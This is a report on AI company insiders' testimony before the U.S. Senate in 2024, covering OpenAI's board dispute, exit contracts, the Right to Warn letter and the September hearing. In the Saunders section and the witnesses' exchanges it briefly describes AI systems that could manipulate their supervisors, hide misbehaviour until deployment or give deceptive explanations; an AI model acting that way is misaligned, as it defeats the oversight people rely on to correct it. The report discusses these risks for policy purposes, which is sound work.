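# AI Company Insiders Before Congress: Their Testimony on AI Risk in 2024 and 2025 and What Followed

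## How did AI company insiders come to testify before Congress?

On September 17, 2024, four people who had worked at OpenAI, Google or Meta, or sat on OpenAI's board, testified about AI before a U.S. Senate subcommittee. All four were insiders, meaning current or former employees, executives or board members of AI companies. The term includes both chief executives who speak for their firms and engineers who quit in protest. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to an authority, Congress or an employer, and not every insider who testifies is one. AI companies had sent executives to testify in 2023. Insiders critical of the companies followed in 2024, largely because of nine months of trouble at OpenAI.

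Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The stated goal of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled definition. The company's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. TIME quotes a looser description from OpenAI, "generally smarter than humans", while a New York Times reporter, in a story carried by The Japan Times (2024), described a program that can do anything a human can. These definitions set different standards, but they share the idea of AI roughly as capable as a person across most tasks.

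Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm, such as from AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or AI that people can no longer control. OpenAI's definition includes incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, quoted that definition in a footnote to a letter.

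### Hearings and bills

Congress holds hearings through its committees and subcommittees. The chair, from the majority party, picks the subject and presides, and the ranking member leads the minority. Democrats held the Senate in 2023 and 2024, so Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member. Witnesses submit written testimony beforehand, then speak for about five minutes. Senators take turns questioning them, usually for five minutes each, and can send written questions afterwards.

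The transcript of a July 2023 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), gives a fair idea of how such hearings work. Five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended. Blumenthal had the witnesses stand and take an oath, as is the committee's custom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, covered short-, medium- and long-term risks in his written testimony but spent almost all of his speaking time on one of them, the misuse of biology. This is normal, so the written statement is the better guide to everything a witness meant to claim. The oath makes it a crime to lie about facts, but it doesn't make a witness's forecasts more accurate.

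A hearing does not change the law by itself. A member of Congress has to introduce a bill, which goes to the committee responsible for the subject, and most bills get no further. If the committee approves the bill, it can go to the full chamber. In the Senate, it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate before a simple majority can pass it. Senators can skip these steps by unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. The other chamber must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. A bill that has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress dies, and its sponsors have to start again.

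### What Blumenthal and Hawley proposed

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley began their AI hearings in May 2023, with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the first witnesses. In July, after leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, Blumenthal praised the effort but called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". He wanted licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, testing by outsiders or a new government body, limits on the use of AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and openness about what models can and cannot do. Hawley cared most about the right to sue AI companies. The two had already introduced a bill to deny these companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

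In early September 2023 the two senators put these ideas into a short outline, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would need a licence from an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to test models before release, manage risks, report incidents and accept audits by that body. People harmed by an AI system could sue the company, which could not use Section 230 as a defence. Developers would have to disclose their models' limits and accuracy and tell users when they were dealing with an AI. The senators also wanted export controls and special protections for children.

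Industry's first response was surprisingly friendly. At a hearing on September 12, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said licensing was a strong start for the most powerful models but not sufficient alone. He also warned against making licences so hard to get that only a few large firms could hold them. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, said uncontrollable AGI was science fiction. Both men's companies had invested heavily in AI, and the senators had no easy way to check their claims against what people inside the laboratories were seeing. The Senate also had nothing to vote on, because the framework was only an outline.

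### The board dispute and the departures from OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking investors. On November 17, 2023, four of them did, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave almost no detail. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors lost their seats, including Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher, who said in May 2024 that the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them.

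It is still unclear how much this dispute was about safety. In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024), both Massachusetts Democrats, cited a press report that the board had worried about selling advances before understanding their consequences. But WilmerHale, the law firm that OpenAI's board hired to investigate, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Later reporting points to doubts about Altman personally. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and one of the four directors, did not want Altman to "have the finger on the button for AGI", according to an Atlantic article that Fortune (2025) quotes, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, expressed similar unease. The episode shows that a board with the formal power to overrule management could not enforce its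 decision, but none of this is evidence that OpenAI had a specific dangerous system.

The next break came in OpenAI's long-term safety work. In July 2023 the company had set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got anything close to this. One of them said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent, which could have meant 5 percent a year, or a little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

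William Saunders, an engineer on the team, resigned in February 2024. Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team. The company said it was spreading the work across its other research teams and had started doing so weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

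Such a reorganisation need not mean less safety work, but the number of safety staff fell too. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in the spring, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. The count is his own, and he was by then a well-known critic. He described people "individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout.

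### The exit contracts

Few of those who left said much about why. On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported one reason for their silence. OpenAI had been giving departing employees an exit contract with a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as writing that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it." Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, stood to lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned in the company. Because OpenAI was growing so fast, that stake could be worth millions of dollars.

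Kokotajlo had refused, and so kept his right to criticise OpenAI. He had joined the company in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. The equity he risked by refusing was worth about $2 million, according to TIME, and made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, by his own estimate. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still limited what he could say.

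OpenAI gave way within a week. Altman apologised on May 18, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Four days later Vox published leaked documents which, as Gizmodo reported, showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. His signature does not prove that he read them, but it makes it harder to believe that he did not know. On May 23 the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their promises not to disparage the company, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI did not say how many people that exception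 left bound. Even if the company never cancelled anyone's equity, the threat of losing it is enough to keep most people quiet.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, gave their names. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Russell had testified with Amodei at the July 2023 hearing.

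The signatories argued that AI companies know a good deal about the dangers of their own systems, have weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Special arrangements of corporate governance would not fix this, they thought; seven months after the OpenAI board's defeat, that was an easy point to make. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements silenced them, and ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it centres on illegal conduct. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

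1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an expert independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, in public too, so long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

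The last request is the hardest for any company to accept because it means tolerating some leaks. The signatories qualified it by saying that once a proper anonymous channel existed, employees should try that first and avoid releasing more than necessary. Until then, employees should stay free to go to the public.

Nothing on the list was addressed to Congress, and the letter accuses no company by name. Warren and Trahan soon described the letter in harsher terms, writing that the signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but those were Kokotajlo's words about his own resignation and do not appear in the letter.

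### Congress writes to OpenAI

Meanwhile, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, through the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. On July 1, 2024, they followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations. In passages that Warren and Trahan quote, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for such reports, required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made employees waive the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers. Existing law already offered this route to insiders worried about dangerous AI.

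Grassley's office received the July 1 letter from the whistleblowers and gave a copy to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post first reported the story on July 13, a day after it reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its new model, GPT-4o, into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

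Lawmakers then sent Altman three letters in under three weeks. The first, dated July 22, came from four Democratic senators, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, and the independent Angus King (U.S. Senate letter, 2024). They asked twelve questions and set a deadline of August 13 for answers. Among other things, they asked whether OpenAI would keep its 20 percent promise, stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, drop subtler penalties such as excluding critics from employee share sales, and let government agencies test its next major model before release.

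OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered on July 31 that the company stood by its 20 percent commitment, spread over several years, and would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, NDTV (2024) reported. Since March, staff had been able to raise concerns through an anonymous "Integrity Line." Altman added on X that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, early access to its next model.

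Kwon conceded less in his reply than he seemed to. The senators had asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, but he reaffirmed only 20 percent of what the company had secured by July 2023, a much smaller amount because OpenAI was adding computing power so quickly. He also said the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, but in the 2023 announcement OpenAI had tied it to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, with the Superalignment team as its main effort. Kwon did not answer the question about share sales and only repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity.

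Grassley wrote to OpenAI on August 1, after his staff had asked twice in July for its employment agreements and not received them, according to the Washington Post story in the Portland Press Herald (2024). He requested the revised contracts, records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and a list of any SEC investigations, all by August 15. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that company policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms in May. On August 8, Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received and what had happened to them. They also asked which document would govern if the employee handbook, which now promised freedom to report, conflicted with a contract an employee had signed.

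The letters show interest from both parties, but because they were requests, OpenAI could decide how fully to answer. They also relied heavily on newspaper reports, many based on anonymous sources. A hearing would let senators question named witnesses with first-hand knowledge under oath. In September Blumenthal and Hawley announced one, titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress. *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed witnesses including Toner, from the board that had dismissed Altman; Saunders, from the Superalignment team; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google AI researcher; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

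## What did the four witnesses tell the Senate in September 2024?

The four witnesses' most alarming statements, about how soon AGI might arrive and whether it could cause human extinction, were forecasts or reports of what others in the industry believed. The witnesses had personally seen weak access controls, launch dates that came before safety work, and promotions for people who shipped products. These more ordinary observations are better evidence, and they bear directly on whether AI companies can police themselves.

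The panel was unusual for the subcommittee. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six of its AI hearings and found that people from the technology industry dominated them. In Leach's reading, senators picked up three of the industry's beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that a hands-off approach is the American one. Leach is a firm critic of the industry and treats most talk of AGI as hype. The insiders agreed that AI could do a lot of good but disputed the other two beliefs.

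### Helen Toner, former OpenAI director

Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until the dispute of November 2023. She also worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which she helped found. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she wrote that the widest gap between insiders and the public concerned AGI. Outsiders tended to see it as science fiction or marketing, but scientists and engineers at companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were entirely serious about building it. Many of them thought they could do it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.

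Toner's eight years in AI policy and two and a half on the board put her in a good position to know what people in the industry thought. But she had not surveyed anyone, so her "many" and "some" are impressions. She made no forecast of her own and wrote that she did not know how long the world had to prepare.

She told the senators that many of the people trying to build AGI believed success would be extraordinarily disruptive at the least, and at worst could kill everyone. Her written statement cited public remarks by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Sam Altman, who had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". She added that others feared a slower process in which people hand more and more decisions to machines until they find they have lost control.

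She then explained why good intentions inside a company might not be enough. Nobody had an agreed way to measure how close a model was to AGI or how dangerous it was. She called current safety methods "bandaids" that were unlikely to hold as systems got smarter. Companies also needed billions of dollars from investors and had to beat their competitors to market. Even a conscientious company therefore had a strong reason to hurry and no clear standard for when a product was safe enough, so some companies did only as much safety work as they could fit in before the launch date.

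Her time on the board, she wrote, had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Blumenthal asked what she had in mind. Her answer, in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), a lightly edited record of the hearing, was a pair of examples:

- OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board to coordinate safety when Microsoft used OpenAI's models. While planning the big launch of GPT-4, Microsoft released the model to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval.
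- OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model behind its new voice assistant, a day before a Google event that it knew might upstage it. People inside the company complained that they could not fully carry out the safety work it had promised.

Toner presented both the India release and the GPT-4o launch as matters of public reporting. The India release happened while she was a director, and she told Hawley that she had confidentiality obligations, so she may have known more about it than she said. The GPT-4o launch came six months after she left the board. She did not say that either release had hurt anyone. The India case is the clearer failure because Microsoft bypassed a formal check, although it is better evidence of Microsoft's conduct than of OpenAI's.

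Hawley then read out part of Altman's 2023 testimony and asked whether it was accurate. Altman had told the subcommittee that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tested it extensively, brought in outside experts for detailed reviews and independent audits, and put robust safety and monitoring systems in place. "I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way," Toner replied. She worried that such a description could cover very different practices. A company can say it tests its models whether it involves its safety team from the moment it conceives a product or hands the team something a couple of weeks before the deadline and asks it to do its best. She specified that she was describing the industry, not particular incidents at OpenAI.

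Toner had said publicly earlier in 2024 that Altman gave OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. When Hawley quoted this and asked her to elaborate, she again discussed the deployment safety board and did not identify a false statement by Altman. She also would not say outright that OpenAI was doing too little. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions about its own progress were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong. Her testimony supports the view that OpenAI's safety process was weak, but it doesn't show that Altman had misled the Senate.

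Toner asked Congress for six things, which she called light-touch measures that would help whether or not AGI was close:

1. Require developers of high-stakes AI to disclose information about their training data, safety tests, risk management, internal use of models and real-world incidents. Congress could start by writing into law the reporting rules that the Commerce Department had proposed that month.
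2. Pay for research into how to measure AI and make it safe.
3. Build up a profession of independent auditors, for example by requiring audits of some systems and having a federal authority license the auditors.
4. Protect whistleblowers who raise safety concerns that existing law does not cover.
5. Get more technical experts into government, partly by speeding up federal hiring.
6. Make clear who is liable when AI causes harm.

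She also wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could phase in as AI advanced. She pointed to "if-then commitments" as a template, in which a developer agrees beforehand to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability.

### William Saunders, former OpenAI engineer

Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became Superalignment, and had the most direct knowledge of how a frontier AI company handled its models. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) called it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years. His main evidence was o1, a model that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal, and had done better than Saunders, who had trained for it for years in high school.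 He also told the senators that o1 was the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

Saunders had left OpenAI seven months before it announced o1, so here he was relying on published results, not on anything he had seen at work. The step from a gold medal to AGI within three years was his own inference, and he acknowledged "significant gaps to close".

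Saunders gave his best-known estimate at the end of the hearing, when Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. He said that when he had thought about it, he saw at least a 10 percent chance of something that "could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, and that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. He was estimating the chance that a system capable of causing a catastrophe would exist, not the chance of the catastrophe itself, and he thought such a system would probably take longer. The estimate is not in his written testimony, and he did not explain how he reached it. He complained that OpenAI was not preparing for a possibility that its own staff took seriously.

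Saunders wrote that for long periods, OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Stealing a model means copying its weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's restrictions. Saunders did not say that anyone had taken them. He gave no dates or technical details, which is sensible in a public hearing but makes the claim hard to check. He attributed the gaps to OpenAI's desire to maintain "research velocity", which made it reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down or make extra work for them.

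Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. When Blumenthal asked about incentives, Saunders said the company would start telling customers that it would ship by a certain date, then settle how much safety work to do, and that office politics affected that decision. He was describing his former workplace, but he named no particular model or launch. Toner had described much the same sequence as something she had heard from across the industry. Such similar accounts from a director and an engineer carry some weight, though both witnesses had also read the same news stories.

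Saunders had worked on the Superalignment team's problem himself, and he told the senators why it was hard. Companies train AI systems partly by having human supervisors reward them when they appear to do the right thing. This works less well once a system can find new ways to manipulate its supervisors, or can hide its misbehaviour until the company has deployed it. Saunders said that no one knew how to solve this for AGI and that his team "had to figure it out as we went along". He said the team's leaders and many key researchers had left because they struggled to get resources. Most of that happened after he had gone, but he had worked under Jan Leike for much of his time at the company and told Blumenthal that he respected Leike's judgement. He predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but he and others who had resigned doubted that it would be ready in time.

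His proposals followed from these experiences. He wanted a clear point of contact in government for employees with concerns, and legal protection for those who used it. He also wanted outsiders to test models before and after release and share the results. He backed the independent oversight body and transparency rules in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Like Toner, he favoured requirements that take effect only when tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level, because companies would then know the rules before spending billions of dollars on a model.

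### David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta

Harris told the senators he knew little about AGI. Between 2018 and 2023 he worked on the Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams at Facebook (later Meta), where he helped lead research on ethical AI and efforts against election interference. By 2024 he was teaching at the University of California, Berkeley, and advising the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. He had helped write two bills on election deepfakes for the group, and both were awaiting the governor's signature.

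In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), Harris wrote that neither of his teams at Meta still existed. He knew the teams from the inside, but he did not say why Meta had closed them or what had happened to their work. He also claimed that trust and safety teams had shrunk dramatically across the industry, citing a report by the advocacy group Free Press and news reports that Elon Musk had let go of 81 percent of Twitter's staff. He had noticed himself that TikTok was an exception and had hired many of the people other companies dismissed, though he warned Blumenthal that the senator would not like this. Much of this evidence is about social media, so we can't learn much from it about how thoroughly companies test new AI models.

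Harris mainly argued that voluntary self-regulation does not work. He said that Facebook decided in 2018 to show users fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family, that TikTok then met the demand for viral videos, and that Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win back users with the same sort of video. Harris was at Facebook when it adopted the policy, but he inferred that the policy helped TikTok grow, which may well have happened anyway. It is still plausible that a company that holds back on its own could lose business to one that doesn't, and Toner and Saunders had the same worry. Harris called the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House a positive step that had produced very little clear progress.

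He said people in at least two of the biggest companies talked about regulators as a bear chasing a group of runners. The bear eats the slowest runner, so a company does not have to be good at safety as long as it can point to another that is worse.

Harris attached to his testimony quotations from ten chief executives, including Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, supporting some kind of AI regulation. But he wrote that he had seen their lobbyists arrive at the last minute "time and again" and change every "shall" in a bill to "may". In a statute, "shall" creates a duty and "may" only gives permission, so the change would make a requirement to label AI-generated images, for example, optional. In reply to Blumenthal's questions, Harris made clear that he had seen this while working on bills in the California legislature, not at Meta. His account is first-hand, but he advocates for the kind of bills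 he said lobbyists were weakening, and he did not name the companies or the bills.

Harris thought the Blumenthal–Hawley framework already contained most of the solutions. He highlighted liability for AI companies and a requirement to embed provenance data, a hard-to-remove signal that AI made the content. During questioning he added licensing, which he compared to the rules for doctors and lawyers, who can lose the right to practise if they break their profession's code. He insisted it was not too late for these measures because many harmful uses of AI had yet to appear.

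### Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google

Mitchell joined Google in 2016 and started its Ethical AI team, which she led with Timnit Gebru. Both co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the harms of ever-larger language models, and Leach writes that Google pushed Gebru out after the paper. By the time of the hearing, Mitchell worked at Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and datasets, but she testified on her own behalf.

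Mitchell's doubts went back to 2015, when she was at Microsoft. In her written testimony (2024), she described showing her image-description system a series of photographs of a huge explosion at an oil storage terminal, which had injured dozens of people. The system commented on how great it was, because it had learned from the captions people post online, which are mostly cheerful. She concluded that developers were overlooking what their systems might do to people.

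Mitchell found that promotions and raises at Google depended on launching things. Preventing problems brought little reward because, as she put it, you are not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist. Harris had heard the same at Facebook from an acquaintance who avoided safety teams because their members had nothing to show in a performance review. Mitchell added that people who work on safety therefore rise more slowly and seldom reach positions where they could change the company. To get around this at Google, she turned good practice into something staff could launch. She and her colleagues invented model cards, short documents that explain what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

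Mitchell said it helps technology companies to have responsible AI teams "so that they can tell senators that they have them", according to Hendrix's transcript, but that these people are usually left out of the room when the companies make critical decisions. She had led such a team at Google, and she based her claim about other companies on talks with friends there. She gave no example of a decision that went wrong because these staff were left out.

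Mitchell thought the deeper problem was scientific, because developers collect as much data as they can without studying it closely and so cannot predict what a model trained on it will do. She compared this to baking a cake without knowing what the ingredients do. She asked for federal funding for research on this problem, and for rules requiring companies to document their data and their analysis of foreseeable harms, in some cases before they start building. Confidential details could go to approved auditors instead of the public. She also wanted stronger support for whistleblowers, labels on AI-generated media, and recourse for people harmed by AI.

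She generally preferred rules about what companies must demonstrate to rules about how they must build their systems. For example, a rule against inferring people's gender might stop a developer from checking whether its model discriminates against women, while a requirement to demonstrate fair treatment would let the developer find the best method.

### How far did they agree?

When Blumenthal asked his closing question about human-level AI, Toner did not reply and Saunders gave his 10 percent estimate. Harris said the date might not matter much to the senators, and Mitchell said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence.

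Without relying on anything she had seen at Google, Mitchell argued that it is a mistake to lump together the many human tasks a system can do well and call the result basically human. In her written testimony she called "general purpose" a myth, because developers who describe a system as general just haven't specified which tasks it is for. That makes the system hard to test, since a test has to measure how well it does something in particular. She suggested that the pursuit of AGI might be "inherently problematic" and that developers would have more control if they built separate models for particular tasks.

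Toner had in effect answered this in her own statement. She agreed that experts disputed the meaning of AGI, but thought Congress could make policy without a perfect definition. She said companies were spending billions of dollars to build machines that could do more and more of what only people used to do, and seemed to be making progress. Toner seems right on this point, because a vague goal can still produce a powerful system. But Mitchell's objection still matters to anyone writing a law, because an inspector needs to know what to look for.

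Mitchell and Saunders also differed about where the danger comes from. Mitchell focused on the training data, and thought that even an extreme case, such as a model that activates weapons while giving deceptive explanations, was most likely when the data contained something similar. If she is right, developers can prevent a lot of harm by choosing the data carefully. Saunders worried about systems that find "novel ways to manipulate their supervisors", which they might learn through rewards in training. Choosing data carefully would protect much less against that. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether models can do things unlike anything in their data, and nobody at the hearing pursued the question.

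Yet the witnesses wanted many of the same policies. Harris, a sociologist, said his Berkeley colleague Stuart Russell had invited him to conferences full of computer scientists who had devoted their careers to stopping AI from wiping out humanity. He found it hard to decide what he thought about that. But he found "almost no disagreement" between the policies they wanted and the ones he wanted for bias, deepfakes and harm to children. Both included liability, licensing, registration and provenance. Mitchell likewise wrote that the solutions to present harms and to existential risk were largely the same.

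All four witnesses wanted binding rules, and none trusted companies to be the sole judges of their own safety. In Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an observer at the hearing identified whistleblower protection, research and training, and independent oversight as recurring recommendations. Toner, Saunders and Mitchell called for whistleblower protection, but Harris did not mention it. Harris and Mitchell wanted labels on AI-generated content, which Toner and Saunders did not propose. Only Harris argued at any length for licensing AI companies, while Toner proposed licensing auditors.

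People with such different fears could agree on a law that lets outsiders inspect AI models, because it would be useful both to someone worried about racial bias and to someone worried about biological weapons. But they would want the inspectors to run different tests, and a legislature with a limited budget would have to choose between them. The date of AGI also matters more than Harris allowed. If AGI is decades away, Toner's light-touch measures leave time to add stricter ones, but if it is three years away, Congress might need the stricter ones almost at once.

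None of the four accepted the objection that senators had heard most often from companies, that regulation would hold back American innovation or hand the lead to China. Toner, who had studied Chinese AI for years, said that China regulated its own companies heavily, had serious economic problems and was struggling to get advanced chips because of American export controls. She added that banks invented better security when they had to bear the cost of credit card fraud. Saunders thought a large AI disaster would damage the industry more than any rule, as Chernobyl had damaged nuclear power, and that a technical lead was worth little if a foreign government could steal the models. These are arguments and analogies, and other experts disagreed about China.

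The witnesses openly disagreed only about models that anyone can download. Harris wanted no exemption for them in any AI law, because a company that releases a model's weights can never get them back. His example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose training data, according to Stanford researchers, included child sexual abuse material. He said that Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, was still hosting versions of it. Mitchell said she had not been aware of this and wanted to look into it. She favoured degrees of openness, in which people might have to identify themselves or complete a training course before downloading a riskier model.

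## How did the senators respond?

Seven senators spoke at the hearing: the Democrats Richard Blumenthal, Dick Durbin, Amy Klobuchar and Alex Padilla, and the Republicans Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn. All of them took the witnesses seriously, and none disputed the warnings about AGI, but hardly any asked about those warnings. Most of their questions were about how AI companies behave, what the law should require, and harms that had already begun, such as deepfakes.

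### Blumenthal and the date of AGI

Blumenthal's opening remarks went further than the witnesses' written statements. Blumenthal said AGI is "very far from science fiction" and that the latest prediction before the committee was one to three years, according to Hendrix's transcript. Toner had attributed that range only to some insiders and had made no forecast of her own. Blumenthal also stated as fact that AI as smart as people could deceive them and have a mind of its own in war, whereas the witnesses had said developers did not yet know how to rule out such behaviour. He later concluded from Harris's story about the bear that all of the technology companies followed the same strategy, though the story concerned at least two big companies.

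Senator Blumenthal was concerned about AI before the insiders testified. In July 2023, he told the subcommittee that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy", according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a page from his office. He had distrusted the companies even earlier because of social media, where he thought Congress had done too little too late. He also had a personal reason to want the insiders' account, because Altman had once assured him in his office that there would be safeguards, including "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses.

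In his closing question, Blumenthal asked about human-level AI. Saunders gave a 10 percent estimate, while Harris downplayed the importance of dates. Blumenthal agreed with Harris, saying the date wasn't that important because people were already suffering abuses that called for action. He added that he would not believe anyone who told him he had five or ten years to spare, because the consequences of getting it wrong were so disastrous, and he compared the problem to preparing for a pandemic.

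Blumenthal was in effect arguing that the high stakes of AGI justify preparing for it early, as a form of insurance. Someone who doubts Saunders's forecast can accept that argument, even though high stakes are no reason to think AGI will arrive early. This made Blumenthal's argument stronger, but it also meant that he had no need to examine the forecast, and he did not ask Saunders where the 10 percent came from.

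Blumenthal got more specific answers when he asked why insiders needed legal protection. Saunders wanted the law to cover reports of a suspected risk to society as well as a suspected crime. Mitchell said she had to teach herself the difference between whistleblowing and breaking a confidentiality agreement, and she wanted an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical question. Toner pointed out that an employee whose concern involves nothing illegal has to guess whether it is financial enough for the SEC to cover. Blumenthal agreed that a company might leave safety controls out of a product without breaking any law, and that whistleblower law might then not protect the person who reported it. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) printed most of this exchange, which is the hearing's clearest example of witnesses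 describing a problem that a bill could fix.

### Hawley and the executives

In his opening remarks, Hawley contrasted the witnesses with the executives who had testified before them. He said the executives had made rosy predictions and always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", while the insiders did not have quite the same interest in cheerleading. This is a fair reason to trust the insiders more than a chief executive on whether a company is careful, but they were not neutral either. Harris was campaigning for AI bills in California, and Mitchell worked for a company that hosts AI models.

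Hawley directed all his questions to Toner. He asked whether Altman's sworn description of OpenAI's safety work matched her experience, and she did not dispute it. Toner added that people at several companies had told her, in effect, "please help us slow down", because they wanted outside rules to point to when the market was pushing them to hurry. Hawley didn't ask which companies she meant, and then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public.

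Hawley finished by asking Toner about China. He said that witnesses over the previous year and a half had usually argued that the United States must not lose the race to China, and that Congress should therefore do little or nothing. He had already praised Toner's written answer to this argument as important and helpful, so he was inviting her to repeat it more than testing it. She called competition with China "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". Hawley never mentioned AGI or human extinction.

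### Can the government do it?

Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, introduced himself as a liberal arts lawyer with some basic questions. He contrasted AI, which private companies were building, with the Manhattan Project, which the government had inspired, paid for and staffed. He doubted that officials could regulate the companies without a team and technology that came close to matching theirs.

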